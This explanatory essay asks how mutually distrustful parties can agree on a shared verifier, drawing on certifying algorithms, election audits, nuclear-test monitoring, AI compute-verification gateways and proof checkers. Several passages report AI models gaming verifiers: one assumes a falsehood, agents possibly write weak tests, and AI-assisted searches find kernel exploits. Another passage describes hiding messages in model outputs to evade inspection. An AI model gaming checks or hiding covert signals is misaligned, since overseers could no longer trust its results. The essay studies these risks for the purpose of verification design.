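# How parties who distrust each other can agree on a shared verifier

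## What does a cheap check rest on?

A sudoku can take half an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. Many other results are also faster to check than to produce, so people can accept them from someone they do not trust by checking the results themselves. Interest in this idea has grown since AI systems began to produce proofs, programs and analyses faster than anyone can read them.

Parties who trust each other least, such as competing firms, opposite sides in a lawsuit or hostile states, have the most to gain from an easy check. But a check always rests on something it does not check, such as a small program, a set of test questions, a shelf of documents or a group of judges. If the two sides cannot agree on that, an easy check does them little good. Computer science, arbitration, arms control and bargaining theory all deal with whether the sides can agree on it, and whether doing so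 is any easier than settling the original dispute.

### Where the gap comes from

Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the rules, while checking a solution means testing only one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI systems, collects examples like this, along with tasks where checking takes about as long as solving, or longer. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

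Answers of the form "there is none" or "there is none better" seem hard to check. Producing a solution is enough to show that one exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every possibility. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes the difficulty as knowing whether you have looked hard enough. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, makes the same complaint about the automated solvers that security analysts use. A solver can print an attack that it finds, but when it reports that no attack exists, or that a configuration is optimal, there is nothing to inspect.

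The solution is to ask a program for evidence along with its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that output each answer with a certificate, also called a witness, from which a user can easily see that this particular answer is right. One of the paper's examples can be restated as a seating problem. A host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two feuding guests share a table. If this is possible, the certificate is the seating plan. If it is impossible, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of guests, say five, each feuding with the next and the last with the first. Alternating tables around the ring puts the fifth guest at the first guest's table, even though they are feuding. The host can see from this ring that no plan will work, without knowing the theorem that such a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible.

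Checkers for such certificates can be very short. In LEDA, a library of algorithms that two of the survey's authors helped build, the module that finds the largest set of non-overlapping pairs in a network has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. This matters because long programs can have bugs. LEDA's test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines was incorrect when first released.

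Preparation can also widen the gap between how hard a task is to solve and how hard it is to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases saves a reader most of the work of following someone else's code. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to check in the way AI training needs, and the first is that everyone agrees what a good solution is. A researcher can choose tasks with that property for a model, but two rivals mostly have to settle the dispute they have, whether or not they agree what a good solution is.

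### Why this appeals to people who want rivals to coordinate

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published design sketches of tools that might help groups reason and coordinate during it. They include negotiation assistants that look for deals that benefit both sides, and assurance technology that would let people rely on agreements nobody can enforce today. In one sketch, each party briefs an AI delegate, and the delegates work through a neutral mediating system that searches for a deal both parties would accept. In another, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and fix its questions in advance. The auditor reads the first organisation's confidential records and gives both organisations the same report. Its operators then delete the data. A Forethought podcast with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discusses an arms-control version, in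 which automated inspection would verify compliance without revealing secrets.

Parties who distrust each other would benefit if a deal were easier to check than to find. A mediator might search through millions of possible deals, far more than either side could examine, and return one. If that deal comes with a certificate both sides can check, neither has to ask who built the mediator or whose interests it favours.

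Much of what the sketches promise has no certificate, though. Nobody knows how to attach a short proof to "this ruling is fair" or "the auditor saw every relevant file", and according to the sketches, the neutrality needed for high stakes is out of reach at present. It isn't clear that a second AI system would solve the problem. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports the view of the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu that AI makes work cheap to produce but not cheap to judge, and that using AI to check AI is a tempting shortcut because two systems that share assumptions can reinforce the same errors. Rivals have the further worry that a shared bias may favour one of them.

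### One certificate in full

Take a small piece of a negotiation where a certificate does exist. Two firms share a quay. A tonne of the first firm's cargo needs one hour of crane time and two square metres of shed. A tonne of the second firm's cargo needs two hours and one square metre. The crane has 8 hours available and the shed has 7 square metres. If the first firm ships x tonnes and the second ships y, the limits are:

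x + 2y ≤ 8 (crane)

2x + y ≤ 7 (shed)

The firms want the largest total, x + y. An AI tool returns 5, reached at x = 2 and y = 3.

Half of this needs only substitution. The crane works 2 + 6 = 8 hours, the cargo covers 4 + 3 = 7 square metres, and the total is 5, so 5 is possible. The other half, that nothing beats 5, is a claim about infinitely many pairs of numbers. But add the two limits together:

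3x + 3y ≤ 15, so x + y ≤ 5.

That settles it. Any plan that respects both limits has to respect their sum, including all the plans nobody tried.

The trick generalises. Multiply each limit by some weight that is zero or more (here one third each) and add up the results. In a general problem of this type, called a linear program, the aim is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where A, b and c hold the given numbers and x is now the whole list of unknowns. The certificate is a list of weights w ≥ 0 with wA ≥ c, and then

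c·x ≤ wAx ≤ w·b

for every permitted x. If the tool's plan makes the left end equal to the right end, no plan can do better. McConnell and colleagues point out that the hard theorem in this area, which guarantees that matching weights exist whenever the problem and its weight-finding counterpart both have solutions, is one the user never needs. Somebody had to find the weights, perhaps on a large computer. Checking them takes multiplication and addition, which a phone can do.

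Solvers work with rounded numbers, so the two values that should match may differ slightly. McConnell and colleagues fix this by having the solver also report which limits its plan uses up completely. The checker then recomputes the plan and the weights from those limits in exact fractions.

Suppose the first firm's engineers built the tool and rigged it to announce a best total of 4, at x = 3 and y = 1, which gives their employer an extra tonne. That plan respects both limits, but to certify it as the best, the tool would need weights that prove x + y ≤ 4. No such weights exist, because the allowed plan x = 2 and y = 3 has a total of 5. The engineers can therefore stop the tool from producing a certificate, but they can't make it produce a valid one for a false answer.

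So the firms don't need to trust the tool, but they do have to agree on the limits of 8 and 7, the crane hours and floor space per tonne, and x + y as the goal. If the first firm persuades everyone that the shed has 10 square metres instead of 7, the sum of the limits becomes 3x + 3y ≤ 18 and the best total is 6, at x = 4 and y = 2. The proof is still valid and as short as before, but the first firm's share has doubled and the second firm's has dropped by a tonne.

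Changing the goal has an even larger effect. With the true limits but a goal of 3x + y, which counts the first firm's cargo three times, the best plan is x = 3.5 and y = 0. Multiplying the shed limit by 1.5 proves that no plan scores higher, because neither firm can ship a negative amount. The certificate is fully valid, even though the second firm gets nothing.

### Names for the parts

The quay has all the parts that matter, and it helps to give them fixed names.

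- The *producer* is whoever or whatever makes the result to be checked. Here it is the AI tool.
- The *verifier* is the whole arrangement that accepts or rejects the result: procedure, tools, inputs and people. It takes in the addition, the paper or phone that carries it out, and whoever measured the shed.
- The *specification* is the exact statement of what a result must satisfy in order to pass. Here it is the two limits and the instruction to maximise x + y.
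- The *trusted base* consists of those parts of the verifier whose failure could let a bad result pass unnoticed. A wrong shed measurement could do that, and so could a broken calculator.
- A *false acceptance* occurs when the verifier passes a result that does not meet the specification.
- A *false rejection* occurs when the verifier refuses a result that does meet it.

Engineers tend to worry far more about false acceptance than false rejection. In Philipp's design, a false rejection reduces coverage but not soundness, meaning that some true results go uncertified but no false result is certified. Between rivals, the difference between the two errors is smaller. A side that benefits from having no agreement gains a little from each false rejection, and may be happy with a verifier that rarely accepts anything.

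The definitions also allow a result to meet the specification without being what the parties wanted. The plan that gives the second firm nothing meets its specification exactly, so accepting it is not a false acceptance.

### Four usual bases

A check usually rests on one of four things, or a mixture of them. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists everyday ways to check a language model's output that match three of them: putting a proof through a proof assistant, running the code, and clicking the link. The fourth is asking people.

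A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software in which people or machines write proofs in full formal detail. Its proof kernel is the small program that checks each step. Checking a proof this way is like checking a restaurant bill with a calculator, in that the result doesn't depend on who wrote it. *Automation and Validation* argues that this answers the question of who watches the watchmen, because if an AI system writes a bad proof, the proof assistant rejects it. A bad proof could pass only if its error happened to exploit an unknown bug in the kernel, and such bugs occur but are rare.

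A rival would do better to tamper with what goes into the kernel than with the kernel itself. An extra assumption buried in a long file makes almost anything provable, and Philipp cites an AI model that learned to satisfy its verifier by assuming a falsehood. A rival could also tamper with the statement to be proved. Philipp describes a solver, Sundance, that ignored some of the commands in its input and so produced a valid proof about a different problem, which a verified checker correctly accepted. This kind of failure doesn't require a rival. *Automation and Validation* mentions collision-avoidance software with a formal guarantee that held only for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

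A test harness comprises the tasks, running environment and scoring rules used to test a system or program. A driving test is one, with its route, car and marking sheet. A rival can tamper with any of these, for example by choosing a route its own pupil has practised, leaking the route beforehand, or deciding which mistakes count. Passing a test is also little evidence about anything the test leaves out. When a reviewer planted 18 errors in one component of Philipp's system, the tests that the AI agents had written for it missed 15, including three dangerous ones that could lead to false acceptance. It took 101 more tests to catch all 18. Philipp's data don't show whether the agents made honest errors or gamed the tests, but a rival who tried to write weak tests could presumably leave at least as many errors undetected.

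The corpus is the body of documents that people check a factual claim against. They typically look up a quotation in the book it supposedly comes from or, more recently, click a link that a chatbot supplied. The click shows that the page exists, but not that it is trustworthy. A rival would exploit this by planting a document, editing one after the fact, keeping an inconvenient one out of the collection, or arguing over which publishers belong in it.

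A panel is the people whose judgement decides whether a result passes, such as a friend whom two others ask to settle a bet. A party can sway a panel through the choice of members, their incentives, the question they are asked and the evidence they see. Some checks that look purely mechanical also rely on a panel. In Philipp's system, AI agents write all the code and proofs and machines check the proofs, but a person still reads each specification and decides whether it captures the intent.

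The quay example also rests on a mixture. The addition is something a kernel does. The 8 and the 7 probably come from a crane log and a floor plan, which form a small corpus. The choice of x + y as the goal rests only on human judgement.

Some tampering has a simple remedy. McConnell and colleagues give the example of checking a program that sorts a list. Checking that the output is in order is not enough, because the program might have returned a sorted list of different numbers, so the checker should keep a private copy of the original input where the program can't reach it. Both firms can likewise keep private copies of the limits once they have agreed on them. This protects an agreed input from later changes but doesn't help the firms reach agreement.

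### The relocation claim

This suggests a general objection to the whole idea: a check may only move the distrust somewhere else. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The rivals distrust the producer.
2. A check removes their need to trust the producer.
3. The check has a trusted base.
4. To use the check, both rivals must accept that base.
5. So their distrust returns at the base, and agreeing on the verifier is as hard as the dispute it was meant to settle.

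We can call this the relocation claim. Philipp comes close to the first half of it when he writes that "zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it." His system removes the solvers, their certificates and the agents' own code from the trusted base. What remains includes a proof kernel, several compilers, some programs that read input files, and the specifications, which he thinks matter most and which no tool can check. But he is describing one engineering project with one owner, so he had no reason to ask whether two hostile owners could agree on that list.

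Premise 1 describes the situation and needs no test. Premise 2 needs testing because it fails wherever a producer can get a bad result past the check, and AI systems rewarded for passing have an incentive to look for ways to do so. The records of proof checkers and public benchmarks provide direct evidence of whether it holds. Premise 3 is hard to dispute as stated, but the size and contents of the base vary from case to case.

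Premise 4 depends on the word "both". Each firm on the quay can do the addition on its own paper, so the firms don't need to share a calculator, but they do need to start from the same two numbers, 8 and 7. Cases in which the parties run separate checks, or rely on different safeguards within one procedure, test how much of the checking they can keep separate.

The second of Step 5's two statements does not follow from the first. Distrust might return at the base in full, in a smaller and more manageable amount, or in a worse form than before. Finding out which requires comparing two disputes. The evidence has to come from rivals who had to agree on a verifier with something at stake, as in arbitration and arms control, and from the theory of how parties bargain over a verifier.

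## When do rivals need the same verifier, and when can each use its own?

Premise 4 of the relocation claim is that both rivals must accept the verifier's trusted base. The firms on the quay had to share their starting numbers, but each could use its own calculator. How much other rivals have to share depends on what they are checking.

If the material is public, anyone can repeat the check, so rivals can each use their own verifier as long as they use the same specification and the same material. If their answers differ, someone has made a mistake, and the rivals can compare their working line by line until they find it. Formal proofs work the same way, since each side can run them through its own proof checker.

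If the material is secret, rivals can't each run their own check. Suppose a software company suspects a competitor of copying its code. The competitor won't hand over its code for comparison, and the first company won't take the competitor's word that nothing matches. Someone or something has to read the competitor's code on terms the competitor accepts and report a result the first company believes. The two companies may rely on different parts of that arrangement, but both have to agree to the same one.

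In the remaining case, the verifier's judgement is itself the standard for the right answer. Suppose a lease lets the rent rise every five years to "a fair level". The landlord's surveyor puts this at 1,200 a month and the tenant's at 900. Comparing their reasoning may not reveal a mistake, because two competent surveyors can weigh the same facts differently. If each party relies on its own surveyor, the dispute remains. They need either a single surveyor or a rule for combining the two figures, such as taking the midpoint. That rule is then part of a shared verifier.

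Rivals who need a shared verifier can sometimes change their agreement so that each can use its own. The landlord and tenant, for example, could tie the rent to a published price index, and each could then work out the new rent alone. This would be a cruder way to set the rent, though, because a price index doesn't reflect defects such as a leaking roof.

### Counting votes without trusting the machine

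Elections have gone through a similar change. After 2002, many American counties bought touch-screen voting machines that kept no paper record. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software alone recorded, counted and reported the votes, so an error in it could change the result without leaving a trace. A losing candidate who suspected such an error would have had to examine the code, which commercial or legal constraints often prevented, and then show that every machine ran that same code all day. Hardly anyone could do this, so everyone else would have had to trust whoever did.

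*On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a requirement that rules out such machines. A voting system is software-independent if no unnoticed fault in its software, whether a bug or sabotage, could change the outcome in a way that nobody could detect. The published version (Rivest, 2008) tests this by supposing that an attacker can secretly replace all the software. If the attacker could then rig the election without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. A paperless touch screen fails this test, while a scanner that counts voter-marked paper ballots passes because people can count the same ballots by hand. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Asking a program for a certificate instead of inspecting its code applies the same idea.

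Counting every paper ballot by hand is slow and usually unnecessary. In *BRAVO*, Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) describe an audit in which officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never gets strong enough, they count every ballot. The audit's *risk limit* is the largest chance it can have of confirming a reported winner who actually lost. Stark (2022) calls BRAVO the simplest and most widely tried method of this kind.

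Take a race that candidate A reportedly won by 55 to 45, with a risk limit of 5%. The audit keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each ballot for A multiplies the score by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, and each ballot for B multiplies it by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The audit confirms A as soon as the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. After n ballots, of which k are for A, the condition is

1.1^k × 0.9^(n−k) ≥ 20.

The score measures how much likelier this run of ballots would be if the reported result were right than if the race were a tie. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, give the rule for any reported share p and risk limit α:

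p^k (1−p)^(n−k) / (1/2)^n ≥ 1/α.

With more than two candidates, the audit keeps a separate score for each loser, as a three-way example in *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) illustrates.

Requiring a score of 20 limits the risk of a false acceptance to 5%. Suppose the race was really a tie, which is the wrong result hardest to tell from a win for A. Half the ballots are then for A, so the average multiplier is ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 1, and the average score over many audits stays at 1. If more than one audit in twenty reached a score of 20 and stopped there, those audits alone would pull the average above 1, so at most 5% can. If B actually won, the average multiplier is below 1 and a false acceptance is even less likely.

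To see how long the audit takes when A did win by 55 to 45, add logarithms instead of multiplying. Each ballot adds on average

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

to the logarithm of the score, which has to climb to ln 20 ≈ 3.0. That takes about 600 ballots. *DiffSum* (2015) gives a shortcut for BRAVO, 2 ln(1/α)/m², where m is the margin as a fraction. Here it is 2 × 3.0/0.1², which again comes to about 600.

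The number of votes cast does not appear in either calculation, so 600 ballots are enough for a city or a country. Closer races need much larger samples, and at a margin of one percentage point the same shortcut gives about 60,000 ballots. Most large races aren't that close. Across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman and colleagues calculated a median expected sample of 307 ballots per state.

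Real audits take more work than this because officials draw ballots in batches, not one at a time. In the 55 to 45 race, a single batch would need roughly 1,600 ballots to have a 90% chance of ending the audit. Zagórski and colleagues designed a stopping rule for batches that needs about half as many ballots as BRAVO does when officials apply BRAVO only at the end of a batch. An overstated margin also adds work. If A won with 52% and not the reported 55%, BRAVO's score tends to shrink. *ClipAudit* (2017) explains that a true result closer to a tie than to the reported figures usually forces a full recount. The recount would then confirm that A won, so the overstated margin adds labour but doesn't change the winner.

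### What the losing candidate still has to trust

Candidate B's supporters don't need to trust the scanner or anybody's arithmetic. They can watch officials read out the ballots and keep their own count on their phones. Jamroga and colleagues argue that auditing software can be trusted if its inputs and intended function are public, because anyone who doubts it can write their own version. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) describes a variant of the audit that people could in principle carry out with dice, pencil and paper.

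The parties can't each take home a copy of the ballots, however, so they have to watch the same draw. If someone swapped the ballots the night before, the audit can only show who won among the swapped ballots. The parties have to trust the custody of the paper from the moment people vote until the audit ends. They also have to trust that the right people voted and that the draw was random, which is why some places roll dice in public. Rivest gives the example of an electronic poll book, the register officials use to check voters in. If it keeps no paper record of each voter, nobody can independently establish how many ballots there should be.

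When a machine prints the ballot for the voter, the printout is evidence only if voters read it. Rivest assumed that enough of them would, and suggested more voter education if the assumption proved false. Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check these printouts and are unlikely to notice altered votes. This is a good reason to prefer hand-marked ballots for an audit between hostile parties.

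When Jamroga and colleagues turned the original definition into mathematics, they also found that it contains no penalty for false alarms. Read literally, it allows a system that raises the alarm after every election, which would suit any candidate who expected to lose. They add that a software-independent system only makes detection possible. Somebody still has to run the audit, and the law has to allow it.

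B's supporters still have to trust something, and in that sense the relocation claim is right about elections. But now they have to trust a set of boxes in a locked room instead of thousands of lines of code. Each party can send someone to watch the room, and the observers don't need to know how to program. Agreeing to guard the boxes before anyone knows who has won is much easier than agreeing afterwards on whether the software could be trusted.

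### Sharing the instruments but not the verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not yet entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates. Stations around the world record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. An international data centre in Vienna collects the recordings and sends them to the participating states, along with bulletins listing the events it has found. The treaty leaves it to each state, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

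A state with its own seismologists can rerun the analysis and add information from its own satellites and instruments. Two states can reach opposite conclusions about the same tremor and the system still works, because each decides for itself whether to protest or impose sanctions. They don't have to agree on a verdict as long as they share a record of what happened. It also helps that whether someone set off a bomb has a right answer, unlike what rent is fair, so states can argue about the evidence and some of them can turn out to be wrong.

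States need a shared verdict, however, when they have to act together. Once the treaty is in force, sending inspectors into a suspected country will require 30 votes from a 51-member executive council. The council will be deciding on access to places that the suspected state controls and might prefer to keep closed. States also share the stations themselves, some of which are in countries that others suspect.

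### Checking computing work that the inspector may not see

States can detect an earthquake with their own instruments, but they can't use them to see what happens inside a rival's data centre. Suppose two rival states agree to run only AI models on an approved list and to declare all training of new ones. Each wants to check the other's data centres, but neither will let the other look around because the data centres hold users' messages, trade secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Here, the *host* is the state that runs a data centre, and the *inspector* is its rival.

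One option is for the rivals to use hardware they both trust, such as a chip with a built-in monitor or a secure data centre whose machines examine the host's records without revealing them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposals for monitoring at the chip, including sealed-off areas within a processor that can confirm what code they run, memory components that monitor the traffic passing through them, and tamper-proof enclosures.

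Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends that researchers largely give up on complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Saboteurs can alter a chip's chemistry during manufacture without adding any components, and even an electron microscope can barely reveal the change. Cankaya says nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. A shared data centre would make the problem worse, because it would contain many complex chips and the host would have to send its confidential data there.

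The two designs fit together. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose records what enters and leaves a data centre, and Cankaya's draft adds a way to examine the records. In outline, it works like this:

1. The host routes every data cable into and out of the data centre through the gateway. Guards and sensors watch for any other way out.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet where the host could hide a message, such as arbitrary port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either. Where it needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them.
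3. A processor that the inspector trusts computes a *hash* of the traffic. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the data. Only hashes go to the inspector.
4. The host stores the full data.
5. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host has to feed the matching data into an isolated room inside its own facility.
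6. The room holds at least three separate computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared work and screens it against the rules. A short verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

If the host can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If it produces the data but the rerun gives a different result, or if the three computers disagree, the two sides have to investigate.

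Step 3 is a risk for the host, because a processor it doesn't trust reads all its traffic and reports to its rival. A splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that sends the same light down two paths, therefore gives the host a copy of everything the processor sends out. The host computes the same hashes from its own traffic and compares them with the processor's. A device belonging to the host then retransmits the hashes with fresh timing, in case the processor tried to signal through tiny variations in the light. Because the host could alter the hashes at this point, a second splitter sends a copy of the retransmitted signal back to the inspector's processor.

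Each side therefore checks the other using electronics that it chose itself. Both sides must inspect the glass splitters, the one-way optical links, the cabling and the enclosures, which are much simpler than the electronics. Either side can take an optical part to a laboratory and cut it open. In Cankaya's scheme, neither side trusts a chip that it didn't make at home, even after inspecting it.

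Rerunning AI work takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to vouch for. Cankaya proposes pairing them with a small trusted computer that gives them the inputs but withholds the output the host claims to have produced, so a sabotaged chip can't use that output to fake a match.

The inspector needs to check only a small sample. If the host misreports a fraction p of its records, then n random checks catch at least one false record with probability

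1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 3,000 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching a host that misreports one record in a thousand. As with the ballots, the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the total number of records. Cankaya adds that a state cheating on an agreement wants to stay hidden, so a single detection can ruin its plan, whereas an openly hostile attacker can keep trying after being detected.

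Secrecy does require the host and inspector to share a verifier, because they still need to accept one gateway, one room and one set of rules. But premise 4 is weaker than it looked, because most of the verifier's electronics need to be trusted by only one side.

### What remains unproven

The gateway is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say it needs empirical validation. They ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, some 2,500 times as much. They point to existing equipment that handles traffic at such speeds, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. At that price, somebody could soon test whether the gateway works.

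A larger difficulty is that the host could hide messages in the text its AI models produce. Rerunning a model can give slightly different results because of rounding, so the check has to tolerate small deviations, and a host can use those deviations as a code. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. In a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

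200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The figure is a worst case, with every chip busy and the host controlling every output. Rerunning the work exactly, down to the last rounding error, would remove the tolerance that the code depends on. Cankaya has demonstrated this with one small model, using an emulator that he describes as a proof of concept.

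Both designs also assume that data can leave the building only through the gateway, but radio signals and power lines can carry data too. Making such channels very slow may be enough for the data centre as a whole. The isolated room needs a far stricter standard, because the inspector's own computer handles the host's secrets there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. That computer could also be programmed to disagree with the others, and each deliberate disagreement would pass one bit to the inspector. The two states would therefore have to agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

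They would also have to agree on what a mismatch means. A hash could fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants a procedure for reliably attributing a mismatch to either malice or error, but he leaves its content open as a partly political question. Neither design would find a secret data centre elsewhere.

Cryptography might eventually make the room unnecessary. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The host could prove that its records match the hashes and that the declared model produced the declared output, and the inspector could check the proof at home. Anyone could then repeat most of the examination, although the gateway would still have to tie the proofs to what the data centre actually did. For now Cankaya treats this as a fallback, because the proofs take so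 much computation to produce. One system he cites needed 803 seconds on a single graphics processor to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, and nobody has yet efficiently reproduced the exact rounding of AI chips inside such a proof.

Even a perfect proof would not settle every rule that states might want, because some rules require judgement. A computer can check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a batch of the model's output amounts to a covert influence campaign is a judgement. Cankaya suggests leaving that judgement to AI inspectors that run inside the room. Three computers running the same AI inspector can confirm that nobody tampered with its answer, but the two states would still have to agree on which inspector to install, much as the landlord and tenant have to agree on a surveyor.

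## Can a proof checker serve as common ground?

A proof checker has the best claim to neutrality of any verifier that rivals might use, because it applies fixed rules to a file that either side can copy and check for itself. In 2026 people used AI to look for ways to make proof checkers accept invalid proofs, which gives some evidence of how reliable the checkers are when the person supplying a proof is determined to cheat.

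### From a proof to checked steps

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. Suppose an AI system offers this proof:

1. a is even, so a = r + r.
2. b is even, so b = s + s.
3. Therefore a + b = (r + r) + (s + s).
4. Rearranging gives a + b = (r + s) + (r + s).
5. So a + b = t + t, with t = r + s, and a + b is even.

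A human reader accepts "rearranging" at a glance, but a proof assistant needs the exact rules of addition that lead from line 3 to line 4, in order. Programs called *tactics* fill in this detail, often by trial and error. Nobody has to trust them, because all they can do is pass a finished proof to the kernel. If a tactic made a mistake and chose t = r in line 5, the kernel would reject the proof because r + r doesn't match a + b. It would likewise reject a faulty proof written entirely by an AI system.

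Lean treats each statement as a type of data and each proof as an object of that type. The object for this theorem contains the number r + s and the chain of named rules behind line 4. Lean's kernel is therefore a type checker, similar to the programs that stop a programmer from adding a date to a name, but more elaborate.

The idea of a kernel goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a 1979 system. Only LCF's rules of inference could create an object of type "theorem", so users could write any procedure around those rules without being able to forge a theorem (manual preface, quoted in Paulson 2012, *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*). Mulligan (2023), in *All watched over by machines of loving grace*, compares this design with the kernel of an operating system, which must also be protected from untrusted software.

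The proof assistant LCF didn't need to keep a proof after checking it, which saved memory when proofs were long. That suits one person using one computer. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) keep the whole proof, so a rival can export it and check it with a different kernel.

### What the parties have to trust

The trusted base of a Lean proof has several layers:

- The *logic* consists of the rules of inference. If they allowed a contradiction, a perfect kernel would still let someone prove anything.
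- The *kernel* has to apply those rules correctly.
- The *compiler and runtime* turn the kernel's code into a working program and supply services such as memory and file access. The operating system and the chip belong here too.
- The *axioms* are statements that a proof may use without proving them. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three, and a command lists the axioms behind any theorem.
- The *statement* is what the proof claims to prove, together with every definition it uses.

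A dishonest producer may also try to bypass the kernel. A Lean file can contain *meta programs*, which run while Lean processes the file and can tamper with Lean itself. The Lean (2026) release notes therefore recommend a separate tool, comparator, for checking proofs that might be dishonest. The parties put the agreed statement in one file and the producer's proof in another. Comparator checks whether the proof is for that exact statement and uses only permitted axioms. The kernel then checks an exported copy of the proof, separately from the producer's code.

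### Why rivals might accept it

Rechecking a proof takes little computing power. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, measures how long each one takes to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time and 10 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop can handle. The fastest checker needs about one minute.

Reading the proofs, on the other hand, is becoming hopeless. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. AI systems also produce such proofs very quickly. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* recalls an old rule of thumb that a person needs forty hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If research papers take twenty times as much effort, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, would take

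166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours.

OpenAI verified it in Lean in 17 hours. The factor of twenty is a guess, but the total would be 6,640 hours even without it. Two rivals checking a proof of that size would have to rely on software.

The parties can choose a checker that neither of them made, or write their own. nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, has fewer than 5,000 lines, so an engineer on each side could read all of it. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests such checkers, lists 36 entries in its round in progress in late 2026, including one in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no expected answer, and ranks false acceptances as worse than false rejections. Fifteen entries, including Lean's official kernel and nanoda, reject all 97 invalid proofs, while nine accept at least one. nanoda also accepts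 148 of the 150 valid proofs and declines the other two, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. These are good results, but the tests cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of.

The 36 entries are also less independent than they look. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Lean4Lean, a checker written mostly in Lean, as derived directly from the official kernel and likely to share some of its bugs. Lean4Lean also runs on Lean's own runtime. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda, another checker, and several entries are versions of a single program for different platforms. Others were written from scratch. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes one that recomputes information it could have taken from the exported file. Two rivals who each picked a checker without looking into its history might end up with near-copies.

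In some of the corner cases, the official kernel rejects a proof that other good checkers accept, and the site allows either answer. If each rival uses its own checker and a proof has to pass both, a side that dislikes the result could choose a checker that rejects the proof. The rivals can make this harder by committing to their checkers in advance and requiring each one to pass the valid tests. A checker that rejects a proof should also report which step failed. Both sides can then examine that step, and the producer can often rewrite it.

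### The attacks of 2026

People who attack a proof checker usually try to prove *False*, a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an attacker who can prove False can prove any theorem.

In March 2026 an AI-assisted search found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Experts had given the searchers better tips for Rocq than for Lean, so these numbers are a poor guide to which system is safer. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, then argued that an exploit of one kernel fails against another. If he was right, rivals could protect themselves by checking each proof with two kernels.

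On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean release notes, only a meta program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and anyone able to run such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect anyone who used comparator.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception. Kumar's file passed Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda.

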